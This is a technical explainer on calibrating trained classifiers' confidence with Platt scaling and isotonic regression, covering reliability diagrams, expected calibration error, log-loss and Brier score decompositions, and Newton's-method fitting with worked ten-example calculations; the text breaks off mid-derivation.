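# Isotonic regression and Platt scaling for calibrating neural-network confidence

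## What does it mean to calibrate a trained network's confidence?

Platt scaling and isotonic regression are two methods for correcting the probabilities that a trained classifier attaches to its answers. A classifier sorts inputs into classes, such as labeling a chest X-ray "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Classifiers built on neural networks usually return a probability along with the class, and that probability often differs systematically from how frequently the answer is right. Both methods leave the network unchanged and learn a function that converts its output into a better probability. Both are older than modern deep learning. John Platt published his method in 1999 for support vector machines, whose raw scores are not probabilities, and Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan applied isotonic regression to the same problem in a 2002 paper.

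Calibration matters when someone acts on the network's confidence. For example, a hospital might have a physician review only the scans on which the network's confidence is below 90%. If a quarter of the diagnoses above that threshold are wrong, many wrong diagnoses will go unreviewed.

### From logit to probability

A network for a two-class problem ends its computation with a single number $z$, the logit, which can take any real value. Large positive logits favor the positive class and large negative ones the negative class. The sigmoid function then squeezes the logit into the range between 0 and 1:

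$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, $z = \ln(p/(1-p))$, so a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 to 0.88, and a logit of −2 to 0.12.

With $K$ classes the network produces $K$ logits, and the softmax function turns them into $K$ probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

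Neither formula ensures that its result matches a frequency in the world. Doubling every logit would raise a sigmoid output of 0.88 to 0.98, but every answer would stay the same, because doubling never changes the sign of a logit. So we can infer very little from accuracy about whether the logits are on the right scale.

### Calibration and how to see it

A two-class model is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives probability 0.8, about 80% turn out positive, and likewise for every other probability it produces. In symbols, with $\hat{p}$ for the model's probability and $Y$ for the outcome,

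$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Calibration is a property of groups of cases. A single case turns out positive or negative, and neither outcome shows that a predicted probability of 0.8 was wrong. Calibration is also a much weaker requirement than accuracy. In a population where 30% of patients are ill, a model that gave every patient a probability of 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling ill patients from healthy ones.

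*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of correction methods, distinguishes two definitions of calibration for problems with more than two classes. Full calibration covers the probability of every class, while top-class calibration requires only that the largest probability match the accuracy. Most of the studies of large networks described below measure top-class calibration.

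A network rarely produces exactly the same probability twice, so researchers check calibration on groups of similar predictions and plot the result as a reliability diagram. In *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005) sorted predictions into ten bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plotted the fraction of positive cases in each bin against the bin's mean prediction. Suppose 200 cases fall between 0.8 and 0.9, with a mean prediction of 0.85, and 140 of them are positive. The point for that bin sits at a height of 0.70, well below the diagonal where a calibrated model's points would lie.

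In a diagram of positive-class probabilities, an overconfident model has points below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left, where cases given a probability of 0.05 might turn out positive 20% of the time. Studies of many-class networks usually plot accuracy against top-class confidence instead. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) explain in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* that bars below the diagonal in these plots always mean overconfidence and bars above it always mean underconfidence.

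The binning in a reliability diagram can mislead. The diagram on its own does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a large gap may rest on only a handful. The number of bins also matters. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different diagrams. They propose choosing the bins with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which is also used to fit isotonic regression.

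Many papers reduce the diagram to a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. Like the diagram, the ECE is sensitive to the choice of bins.

### Correcting a frozen network

Correcting a network's confidence after training leaves its weights unchanged. An engineer runs the network on a calibration set, which consists of labeled examples not used in training, and records each output with its true label. The engineer uses these pairs to fit a calibration map, a function from the network's output to a corrected probability, and then applies it to every new output. Because the map needs only the network's outputs, it also works when the network's internals are inaccessible. But it gives the same corrected probability to any two cases with the same output, however different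 their inputs are.

Platt scaling passes the logit through a second sigmoid, $\sigma(az + b)$, and fits the slope $a$ and the shift $b$ to the calibration set. Isotonic regression fits the step function closest to the labels, requiring only that a higher logit never receive a lower probability.

Fitting the map on the training examples fails, even though they are plentiful and already labeled, for a reason Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana explain. Suppose the network has learned its training set perfectly, so that every negative example has a logit below −3 and every positive example has a logit above 3. A step from 0 to 1 between those values then fits the labels without error. Isotonic regression finds that step. A sigmoid can get arbitrarily close to it by growing steeper, and every increase in steepness improves the fit. Either map would therefore output only values at or near 0 and 1. The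 network does make mistakes on new cases, and each mistake would then have a confidence of about 100%.

The bias is most extreme when the classifier separates the training classes perfectly, but it also occurs without perfect separation. *Probability calibration*, from the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, notes that a classifier performs better on its training data than on new data, so a calibration map fitted to the training data pushes probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

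Training data can hide miscalibration almost completely. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) trained an image network to tell cars from trucks, using 10,000 images and 100 passes through them. By the end, the calibration error on the training images was approaching zero, so a reliability diagram drawn from them would have shown almost no miscalibration. On new images, the calibration error was close to the network's error rate. This happens when a network puts nearly full confidence in every prediction, because the gap between confidence and accuracy is then roughly the share of wrong answers.

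A third set is needed for testing because the engineer fitted the map to the calibration set, so measurements on that set will make the map look better than it is. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for calibration and 10,000 for testing for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. They note that the calibration set can be the same one engineers already hold back to choose training settings, so calibration need not require extra data. They also assume that all three sets come from the same distribution, but data in real deployments often come from a different one.

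When labeled data are too scarce to split into three sets, scikit-learn can use cross-validation. It splits the data into several parts, trains a copy of the model on all but one, collects predictions on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Every prediction used to fit the map therefore comes from a model that did not train on that example. Repeated training usually takes too much compute for a large network, so a separate calibration set is more practical.

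### How the need for correction changed

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana compared ten kinds of learning method on eight two-class problems, with 4,000 training cases and 1,000 calibration cases for each problem. Neural networks appeared to need correction least. Their reliability diagrams followed the diagonal closely. Correction seemed to help a little on only one problem, forest cover, and might have done slight harm on the others. The diagrams show each method at its best, because the researchers picked the best-calibrated model from many variants for every problem.

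Twelve years later Guo and colleagues reported the opposite for deep networks. On CIFAR-100, a five-layer network of 1990s design (LeNet) had an ECE of 4.85%, while a much more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) reports, from the same study, that a Wide ResNet had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. Its ECE was 15.0%, the same as the difference between the two averages. Gaps in opposite directions would cancel in the averages but not in the ECE, so practically every bin must have been overconfident. The problem was widespread but not universal. On house numbers from street photographs, where the network's error rate was under 2%, the ECE was 0.44%.

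The likely cause is the training objective. These networks learn by minimizing log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Once a network classifies its training examples correctly, its accuracy on them cannot rise, but log-loss can still fall if the logits grow. The figures below show this for one two-class answer as its logit doubles.

| Size of logit | Confidence | Log-loss if the answer is right | Log-loss if the answer is wrong |
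|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 8.0003 |

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger logits always lower the training loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) notes that when a model can separate its training classes perfectly, driving the loss towards zero requires weights that grow without limit. On new data the network also makes mistakes, and larger logits increase the loss on those. Mukhoti and colleagues observed this in a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. After the 150th pass through the data, the log-loss on test images began to rise, entirely because of images that the network misclassified.

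In one CIFAR-100 run by Guo and colleagues, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test log-loss got worse, so an engineer who cares mainly about accuracy has little reason to stop training earlier. They also found that deeper and wider networks, and networks with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), had higher calibration error, though they did not claim to have shown causes. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* proves that plain logistic regression is overconfident too, even when the model has the correct form and the examples far outnumber the parameters.

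The 2017 result did not hold for all later networks. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that some of the newest, notably the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Neither uses convolutions, the sliding local filters that earlier image networks relied on. The amount of pretraining data did not explain the difference, and the researchers suspected that the architecture did.

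*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found a third pattern when it compared three recent vision models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The recent models were more accurate but worse calibrated, and they tended to be underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, which would put its average confidence at about 77% if it was underconfident in every bin. The Vision Transformer, one of the older models, was right on 81.8% with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number and is equivalent to Platt scaling without the shift, cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021.

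The same correction could worsen calibration on degraded images. When Hekler and colleagues added blur, noise, fog and similar corruptions, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which brought the recent models' initially low confidence closer to their accuracy. A map fitted on clean images had already raised that confidence. For EVA, ECE was 0.018 higher with temperature scaling than without it at the second-worst level of corruption, and 0.034 higher at the worst.

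It is unclear how far the finding generalizes. It rests on one trained version of each of six architectures, and the study did not test whether the underconfidence comes from the design, the pretraining data or the training recipe. The pattern changed again on four sets of medical images, where both the older and newer convolutional designs were better calibrated than the transformers. Corrupting the skin-lesion images increased both calibration error and classification error for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT.

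Work from 2026 is also mixed on whether networks tend to be overconfident. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still describes overconfidence as the usual fault of neural networks, while *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of five large models for forecasting time series, found no systematic overconfidence or underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models asked to state their confidence in words or numbers put it too high on some tasks, such as logical reasoning, and too low on some easy ones. An engineer therefore cannot tell from a network's age or size whether its confidence should be raised or lowered, and has to check on held-out examples. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can both raise or lower probabilities.

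## What do log-loss and the Brier score reward?

To find out whether a correction helped, an engineer has to score probabilities against outcomes. The two usual scores are log-loss and the Brier score. For a two-class model that gives probability $\hat{p}$ to the positive class, with $y = 1$ for a positive outcome and $y = 0$ for a negative one, they are

$$\text{log-loss} = -y\ln\hat{p} - (1-y)\ln(1-\hat{p}), \qquad \text{Brier score} = (\hat{p} - y)^2.$$

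Log-loss is the quantity that networks minimize in training. Each score is an average over all the examples, and lower is better. With more than two classes, the Brier score usually adds up the squared differences for every class. On a two-class problem, that version gives twice the number above, so Brier scores from different papers may be on different scales.

The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. The table shows each score's penalty when a model assigns a probability to an event that does not happen.

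| Probability given to the event | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.360 | 0.916 |
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 2.303 |
| 0.99 | 0.980 | 4.605 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 6.908 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, the penalty for one wrong forecast is at most 1, so raising its confidence from 0.99 to 0.999 adds almost nothing. Under log-loss, each extra 9 in the confidence adds about 2.3 to the penalty, and one wrong forecast of exactly 1 makes the average infinite, however good the other forecasts are. This happens in practice because isotonic regression can output exactly 0 or 1.

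### Ten examples

An invented calibration set has ten examples, sorted by logit. The sign of the logit matches the label on eight of them. The network's two mistakes are a positive example with a logit of −2 and a negative example with a logit of 1.

| Logit | Probability | Label | Brier score | Log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.049 |
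| −2 | 0.119 | 1 | 0.776 | 2.127 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.313 |
| −0.5 | 0.378 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.474 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0 | 0.534 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.049 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1 | 0.000 | 0.018 |
| **Average** | | | **0.169** | **0.496** |

Five of the ten cases are positive, so the base rate is 0.5. A model that gave every case a probability of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.250 and a log-loss of 0.693, both worse than the network's.

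The two mistakes account for 78% of the network's total Brier score and 69% of its total log-loss, so at moderate confidence, mistakes don't dominate log-loss more than they dominate the Brier score. At extreme confidence, a mistake increases log-loss far more. If the third example had a logit of −8 instead of −2, the Brier score would rise only to 0.191, but log-loss would more than double, to 1.084.

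These averages do not show that the network is miscalibrated. If its ten probabilities were exactly right, the expected Brier score would be 0.120 and the expected log-loss 0.378. Both actual scores are worse, but by less than one standard deviation of the chance variation (0.058 for the Brier score and 0.165 for log-loss). Ten examples are enough to illustrate the arithmetic but far too few to diagnose a real network.

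### Why the true probability scores best

Both scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. They are in fact strictly proper: every other report does worse. Suppose an event has true probability $p$ and the model reports $\hat{p}$. The expected Brier score is

$$p(1-\hat{p})^2 + (1-p)\hat{p}^2 = (\hat{p}-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when $\hat{p} = p$. For log-loss, the expected score is $-p\ln\hat{p} - (1-p)\ln(1-\hat{p})$, and its slope as $\hat{p}$ changes is

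$$\frac{\hat{p}-p}{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}.$$

The expected score falls as $\hat{p}$ increases toward $p$ and rises as $\hat{p}$ increases beyond $p$, so it is lowest at $\hat{p} = p$.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property, such as the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30. A correction fitted to that score would push every probability to 0 or 1.

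The scores also differ in how heavily they penalize a small error. Under the Brier score, the expected extra penalty is $(\hat{p}-p)^2$ whatever the true probability. Under log-loss, it is approximately $(\hat{p}-p)^2 / (2p(1-p))$, as *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) derives from the curvature of each score. Log-loss therefore penalizes an error of one percentage point about five times as heavily when the true probability is 0.05 as when it is 0.5.

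### Calibration error and refinement error

The formula for the expected Brier score also separates two ways in which a model can do badly. Take all the cases to which a model gives the same probability $\hat{p}$, and let $c$ be the share of them that turn out positive. Their average Brier score is $(\hat{p}-c)^2 + c(1-c)$. Averaging over all the groups gives

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\text{average of } (\hat{p}-c)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } c(1-c)}_{\text{refinement error}}.$$

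Calibration error is the loss from assigning a group the wrong probability. Refinement error is the loss from mixing positive and negative cases within a group, and it is zero when every group is entirely positive or entirely negative. Log-loss splits in the same way. Its calibration error is the average of $c\ln\frac{c}{\hat{p}} + (1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-\hat{p}}$ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and its refinement error is the average of $-c\ln c - (1-c)\ln(1-c)$ (the entropy).

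Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, and 70 of them are ill. It gives each of another 100 a probability of 0.1, and 30 of them are ill. The table compares this model with a corrected version, which reports 0.7 and 0.3, and with a constant forecast of 0.5.

| | Brier: calibration | Brier: refinement | Brier: total | Log-loss: calibration | Log-loss: refinement | Log-loss: total |
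|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 0.611 | 0.765 |
| Corrected (0.7 and 0.3) | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Constant (0.5) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The original model separates the two groups, but it is overconfident, so it only ties with the constant forecast on the Brier score and does worse on log-loss. Correcting its two predicted probabilities produces the best of the three forecasts on both scores, although the correction adds no information about any patient.

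*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) credits the Brier score version of the split to a 1963 paper by Sanders. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extends it to every strictly proper score and any finite number of outcomes, and notes that DeGroot and Fienberg had already covered the two-outcome case in 1982.

Guo and colleagues found that a network's test log-loss can get worse while its accuracy improves. This may happen because growing overconfidence raises the loss by more than better separation of the classes lowers it. Berta and colleagues estimated calibration error and class-separation error while an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, and found that the two reached their minimums at different times. Stopping when total loss is lowest is then a compromise that is best for neither. Berta and colleagues recommend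 stopping when the loss *after* temperature scaling is lowest, since an engineer can remove much of the calibration error later.

### Judging a correction by the change in score

A model can have a low Brier score and still be poorly calibrated if its refinement error is low enough. The change in score when an engineer recalibrates a frozen network is easier to interpret.

A calibration map receives only the network's output, so it cannot split a group of cases that share an output. It can only change the group's probability or merge the group with another by giving both the same probability. Changing the probability without merging doesn't affect refinement error, while merging raises it or leaves it the same. In the example above, merging the 70% group with the 30% group would raise the Brier refinement error from 0.210 to 0.250. Berta and colleagues prove that, for any proper score, refinement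 error is the lowest expected score that any map applied to the network's output could reach, and calibration error is the rest of the network's expected score.

If the expected score improves after a correction, the improvement must have come from lower calibration error. The score already includes any loss from removing useful distinctions between examples. Platt scaling with a positive slope never merges two different logits, so it leaves refinement error unchanged. Isotonic regression gives runs of neighboring examples the same probability, so it can lose some of the separation between them.

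In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues use this change as their main measure and call it Post-Hoc Improvement. It is the average test-set score of the original predictions minus that of the corrected ones, so a positive value means the correction helped.

On a finite test set, the change in score after calibration is only an estimate, and a small change may be noise. It measures how much the total score improved, not how much calibration error remains. It isolates the effect of calibration only if the same trained network produced both sets of predictions. Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) note in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* that their corrected models trained on fewer examples than the uncorrected ones, because they took the calibration examples out of the training data. They therefore could not fully separate the effect of the correction from the effect of the smaller training set.

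### What the expected calibration error misses

Many studies of neural networks report the ECE instead. For a two-class model with $N$ predictions sorted into bins, it is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share positive in bin } b - \text{mean prediction in bin } b\,\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$. The formula contains nothing like refinement error, so a constant forecast at the base rate has an ECE of zero on the ten examples and close to zero on new data with the same base rate.

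*Calibeating: Beating Forecasters at Their Own Game* gives an example in which it rains on odd days and stays dry on even days. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 1/4. A forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days is miscalibrated but more useful, and has a Brier score of only 1/16.

The same thing happens on real data. Manokhin and Grønhaug compared 21 models on two-class problems with tabular data, including one that simply predicted the base rate. The base-rate model had the best average rank on a calibration measure related to ECE. It trailed most of the others on log-loss, though a plain multilayer perceptron, naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbors tended to do even worse.

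The bins cause further trouble. Here is the ECE of the uncorrected network on the ten examples, with bins of equal width:

| Number of bins | ECE |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.289 |

With one bin, the ECE is zero because the network's mean prediction happens to equal the base rate, so predictions that are too high cancel those that are too low. With ten bins, six examples are alone in their bins and the other four share bins in pairs with matching labels, so the ECE is the average distance between a prediction and its label. Even if all ten probabilities were exactly right, the ECE with each example in its own bin would average 0.240, so an ECE of 0.289 is very weak evidence of miscalibration.

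More data improves the estimate only slowly. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, cite a bound under which the squared error of the estimate behaves like $M/N + 1/M^2$, with $M$ bins and $N$ examples. The best number of bins then grows with the cube root of $N$, so eight times as many examples justify only twice as many bins. Estimation is harder for real networks because most of their predictions are very confident. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, note that one or two of the usual 10 to 20 bins typically contribute most of the ECE.

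Binned estimates also make corrections that use bins look better than they are. Histogram binning, for instance, sorts the calibration examples into bins and replaces each prediction with the frequency observed in its bin. This comes close to minimizing ECE directly, and ECE doesn't penalize the loss of distinctions between predictions in the same bin. Nixon and colleagues found that histogram binning cut a network's ECE on CIFAR-10 by 71%, from 0.024 to 0.007, but cut the error computed separately for each class by only 30%, from 0.030 to 0.021. In *CalArena*, binning methods likewise ranked well on ECE but poorly on the Brier score.

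ECE is still useful as a description because it is in units of probability, which makes it easier to explain than a log-loss of 0.496. But an engineer who chose between corrections by ECE alone could end up with the constant forecast, so the choice should be based on a proper score.

### Both scores add up the costs of decisions

Infinitely many scores are proper, so propriety alone doesn't determine which one to use. The choice is clearer if we treat each score as a sum of losses from yes-or-no decisions.

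Suppose someone says yes whenever $\hat{p}$ is at least some threshold $t$, with a loss of $t$ for a false alarm and $1-t$ for a missed positive. If the true probability is $p$, the expected loss is $(1-p)t$ for saying yes and $p(1-t)$ for saying no. Saying yes has the smaller expected loss exactly when $p$ is above $t$, so $t$ is the right threshold for these losses. A low threshold suits someone for whom a miss is much worse than a false alarm, as in screening for a dangerous disease.

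Now add up these costs over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving threshold $t$ a weight $w(t)$. A positive case costs something only at thresholds above $\hat{p}$, where the decision is no. A negative case costs something only at thresholds up to $\hat{p}$. The totals are

$$\int_{\hat{p}}^{1} w(t)(1-t)\,dt \;\text{ if } y = 1, \qquad \int_{0}^{\hat{p}} w(t)\,t\,dt \;\text{ if } y = 0.$$

A weight of 2 at every threshold gives totals of $(1-\hat{p})^2$ and $\hat{p}^2$, which is the Brier score. The weight $w(t) = 1/(t(1-t))$ gives $\int_{\hat{p}}^{1} dt/t = -\ln\hat{p}$ and $\int_0^{\hat{p}} dt/(1-t) = -\ln(1-\hat{p})$, which is log-loss. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) works through the Brier case and leaves log-loss as an exercise. Some authors build the factor of 2 into the costs instead of the weights, which doesn't change any rankings.

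On the ten examples, a threshold of 0.5 gives one miss and one false alarm, each with a penalty of 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 gives no misses and three false alarms (the negative cases with logits of −1, −0.5 and 1), each with a penalty of 0.1. Adding up these penalties over every threshold with a weight of 2, then dividing by ten, again gives 0.169. Accuracy uses only the threshold of 0.5, where both kinds of error have the same penalty.

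Schervish studied this representation, which covers essentially every proper score, in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989). In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), Flores, Schiff and colleagues trace the integral to 1966 work by Shuford and others and credit Schervish with interpreting it as a sum over decision problems.

The weights explain the table of penalties at the start. Log-loss weights a threshold of 0.01 about 25 times as heavily as a threshold of 0.5, while the Brier score weights them equally. Log-loss spreads its weight evenly on the logit scale. The thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1 together get as much weight as those between 0.5 and 0.917, because the odds grow by a factor of 11 in both ranges.

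Plaud and colleagues use the threshold form to score language models whose probabilities are not directly available. For each example, they draw a random threshold and learn only whether the model's probability exceeds it. A suitably weighted average of the resulting losses is an unbiased estimate of either score. The random thresholds add a variance of at most 1/3 per example for the Brier score, but there is no limit for log-loss, because a sufficiently confident mistake can add any amount.

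### When the scores disagree

If one model has a lower loss than another at every threshold, it does better on every proper score. Otherwise, which model does better can depend on how the score weights the thresholds. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from forecasts of solar flares one day ahead. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's, 0.184 against 0.193. But the Korean forecast's log-loss was infinite, because it had given a probability of zero to something that happened, while the Dublin forecast's was 0.587. The Dublin forecast had the lower loss at thresholds up to about 0.3, and the Korean one did above 0.5.

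The ranking by Brier score also depends on whether the forecasts are recalibrated. The Korean forecast was well calibrated, while the Dublin one was better at separating days with flares from days without. Based on the published decomposition of the scores, isotonic regression fitted to the same days would bring the Brier scores to about 0.176 for the Korean forecast and 0.159 for the Dublin one, reversing the ranking. Fitting and scoring on the same days makes both scores too optimistic, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

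The case for log-loss is strongest when rare events matter. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and one model predicts 0.01% while another predicts 2.5%. The first model has the lower expected Brier score, even though it understates the risk by a factor of 100. Its excess loss, compared with predicting the true probability, is 0.000098, against 0.000225 for the second model. Under log-loss the second model does better, with an excess loss of 0.006 against 0.036. *The problem with the Brier score* makes this objection and concludes that the Brier score should not be used to calibrate forecasts at all, because it encourages very small or zero probabilities.

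That conclusion seems too strong. The first model misleads people whose thresholds lie between 0.01% and 1%, while the second misleads those between 1% and 2.5%. The second range is wider in probability but much narrower in log-odds, so the better model depends on who will use it. For a network that screens for rare but catastrophic failures, the first range probably matters more, and log-loss is the better guide. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also recommends log-loss where the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters. With three or more classes, log-loss is also the only proper score, up to scaling and adding constants, that depends only on the probability given to the class that occurred.

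The case for the Brier score is that a few examples cannot dominate it. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, objected that log-loss makes it "an unforgivable sin" to call something extremely improbable impossible. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues chose the Brier score as their main measure for the same reason. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit tasks where overconfidence is less dangerous.

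Both scores are quick to compute, and a disagreement between them is informative. Manokhin and Grønhaug interpret a worse rank on log-loss than on the Brier score as a sign of occasional extreme mistakes, and give k-nearest neighbors as an example. If that pattern appears after a correction, it is worth checking for probabilities at or near 0 and 1 before deciding that the correction failed everywhere.

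Another objection to both scores is that they include thresholds nobody would use. Flores and colleagues propose bounded versions that cover only a chosen range of thresholds. They tested these on models of breast cancer risk, where guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a risk of between 1.66% and 3%. A model they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind had a Brier score of 0.0415, much worse than the ordinary version's 0.0263. But its bounded Brier score, over the range that matters to doctors, was better, at 0.000545 against 0.000662.

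The bounded Brier score is computed by moving every prediction outside the range to the nearest end of it, scoring the result, subtracting the score the labels would get if they were moved the same way, and dividing by the width of the range. This score is proper but not strictly proper. For a patient whose true risk is 20%, a model could report 4% or 90% and get the same score, since both lie above the range.

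## How is Platt scaling fitted to a network's outputs?

Platt scaling maps a network's logit $z$ to the corrected probability $q = \sigma(az + b)$, so the corrected log-odds are a linear function of the logit, $\ln(q/(1-q)) = az + b$. The slope $a$ stretches or compresses the logits. With no shift, a slope of 0.5 lowers a probability of 0.98 (a logit of 4) to 0.88. The shift $b$ multiplies the odds of the positive class by $e^b$ for every input, so a shift of −2.3 divides those odds by about ten. The corrected probability crosses 0.5 at $z = -b/a$ instead of at zero, so a nonzero shift can change some of the network's answers as well as its confidence.

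Some two-class networks produce two logits and pass them through a softmax. For these networks, $z$ is the positive-class logit minus the negative-class logit, because the softmax probability of the positive class equals the sigmoid of that difference.

### What holds at the best fit

The engineer picks the $a$ and $b$ that minimize total log-loss on the calibration set. For one example, log-loss changes with $q$ at the rate $(q-y)/(q(1-q))$, and $q$ changes with $az+b$ at the rate $q(1-q)$. The product is simply $q - y$. A small increase in $b$ raises $az+b$ by the same amount, and a small increase in $a$ raises it by $z$ times as much. At the minimum both total rates of change are zero:

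$$\sum_i (q_i - y_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i z_i\,(q_i - y_i) = 0.$$

The equation on the left makes the corrected probabilities add up to the number of positive examples, so their average equals the base rate. The equation on the right removes any linear trend in the errors across logits, so the probabilities can't be too high on the whole at large logits and too low at small ones. They can still be too high in the middle and too low at both ends, so the two equations don't guarantee calibration.

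The logits of the ten examples form five pairs of equal size and opposite sign. With $b = 0$, the two probabilities in each pair add up to 1, so the total is 5 for any slope, which matches the five positives. The slope $a$ must then make $\sum z_i q_i$ equal the sum of the positive cases' logits, which is −2 + 0.5 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 7.5. The uncorrected network, with $a = 1$, gives 8.68, so its logits are too large in magnitude for these labels. A slope of 0.70 gives 7.5.

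This correction lowers the log-loss from 0.496 to 0.476 and the Brier score from 0.169 to 0.161. Both improvements are optimistic because the same ten examples were used for fitting and scoring. The slope is also very uncertain. Its standard error, calculated from the curvature of the loss at the minimum, is about 0.43, so these data are compatible with a slope of 1 and no miscalibration.

### Finding the minimum

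The loss has no false minima in which a search could get stuck. Its matrix of second derivatives is

$$H = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\begin{pmatrix} z_i^2 & z_i \\ z_i & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ move in the direction $(u, v)$, the curvature of the loss is $\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)(uz_i+v)^2$. This is never negative, so the loss is convex. If the calibration set has at least two different logits, $uz_i+v$ cannot be zero for every example, so the curvature is always positive and the loss is strictly convex.

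Newton's method uses this matrix to choose its steps. At the current values of $a$ and $b$ it approximates the loss by a quadratic with the same slope and curvature, and jumps to the bottom of that quadratic:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} \leftarrow \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix} - H^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} \sum_i z_i(q_i-y_i) \\ \sum_i (q_i-y_i)\end{pmatrix}.$$

The fit starts at $a = b = 0$, where $q$ is 0.5 for all ten examples. The slope of the loss with respect to $a$ is −7.5 there and the curvature is 15.125, so the first step takes $a$ to 7.5/15.125, or 0.496. The next three steps take it to 0.659, 0.695 and 0.697, and $b$ stays at zero throughout.

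John Platt's original code used the Levenberg–Marquardt method, with a simple rule for adjusting the step size, and may fail to reach the minimum. Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, replaced it with Newton's method plus a safeguard that starts with the full step and halves it until the loss falls by enough. Their algorithm also adds $10^{-12}$ to the diagonal of $H$, so that the step is defined even when all the logits are equal.

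They also repaired the arithmetic. Suppose $az+b$ is 64 for a negative example. The correct log-loss is 64, but in ordinary double precision $q$ rounds to exactly 1, and a program that then computes $\ln(1-q)$ has to take the logarithm of zero. Platt's code substituted −200 for that logarithm, which makes the penalty 200. Writing $s$ for $az+b$ and $t$ for the label, an equivalent formula avoids the subtraction:

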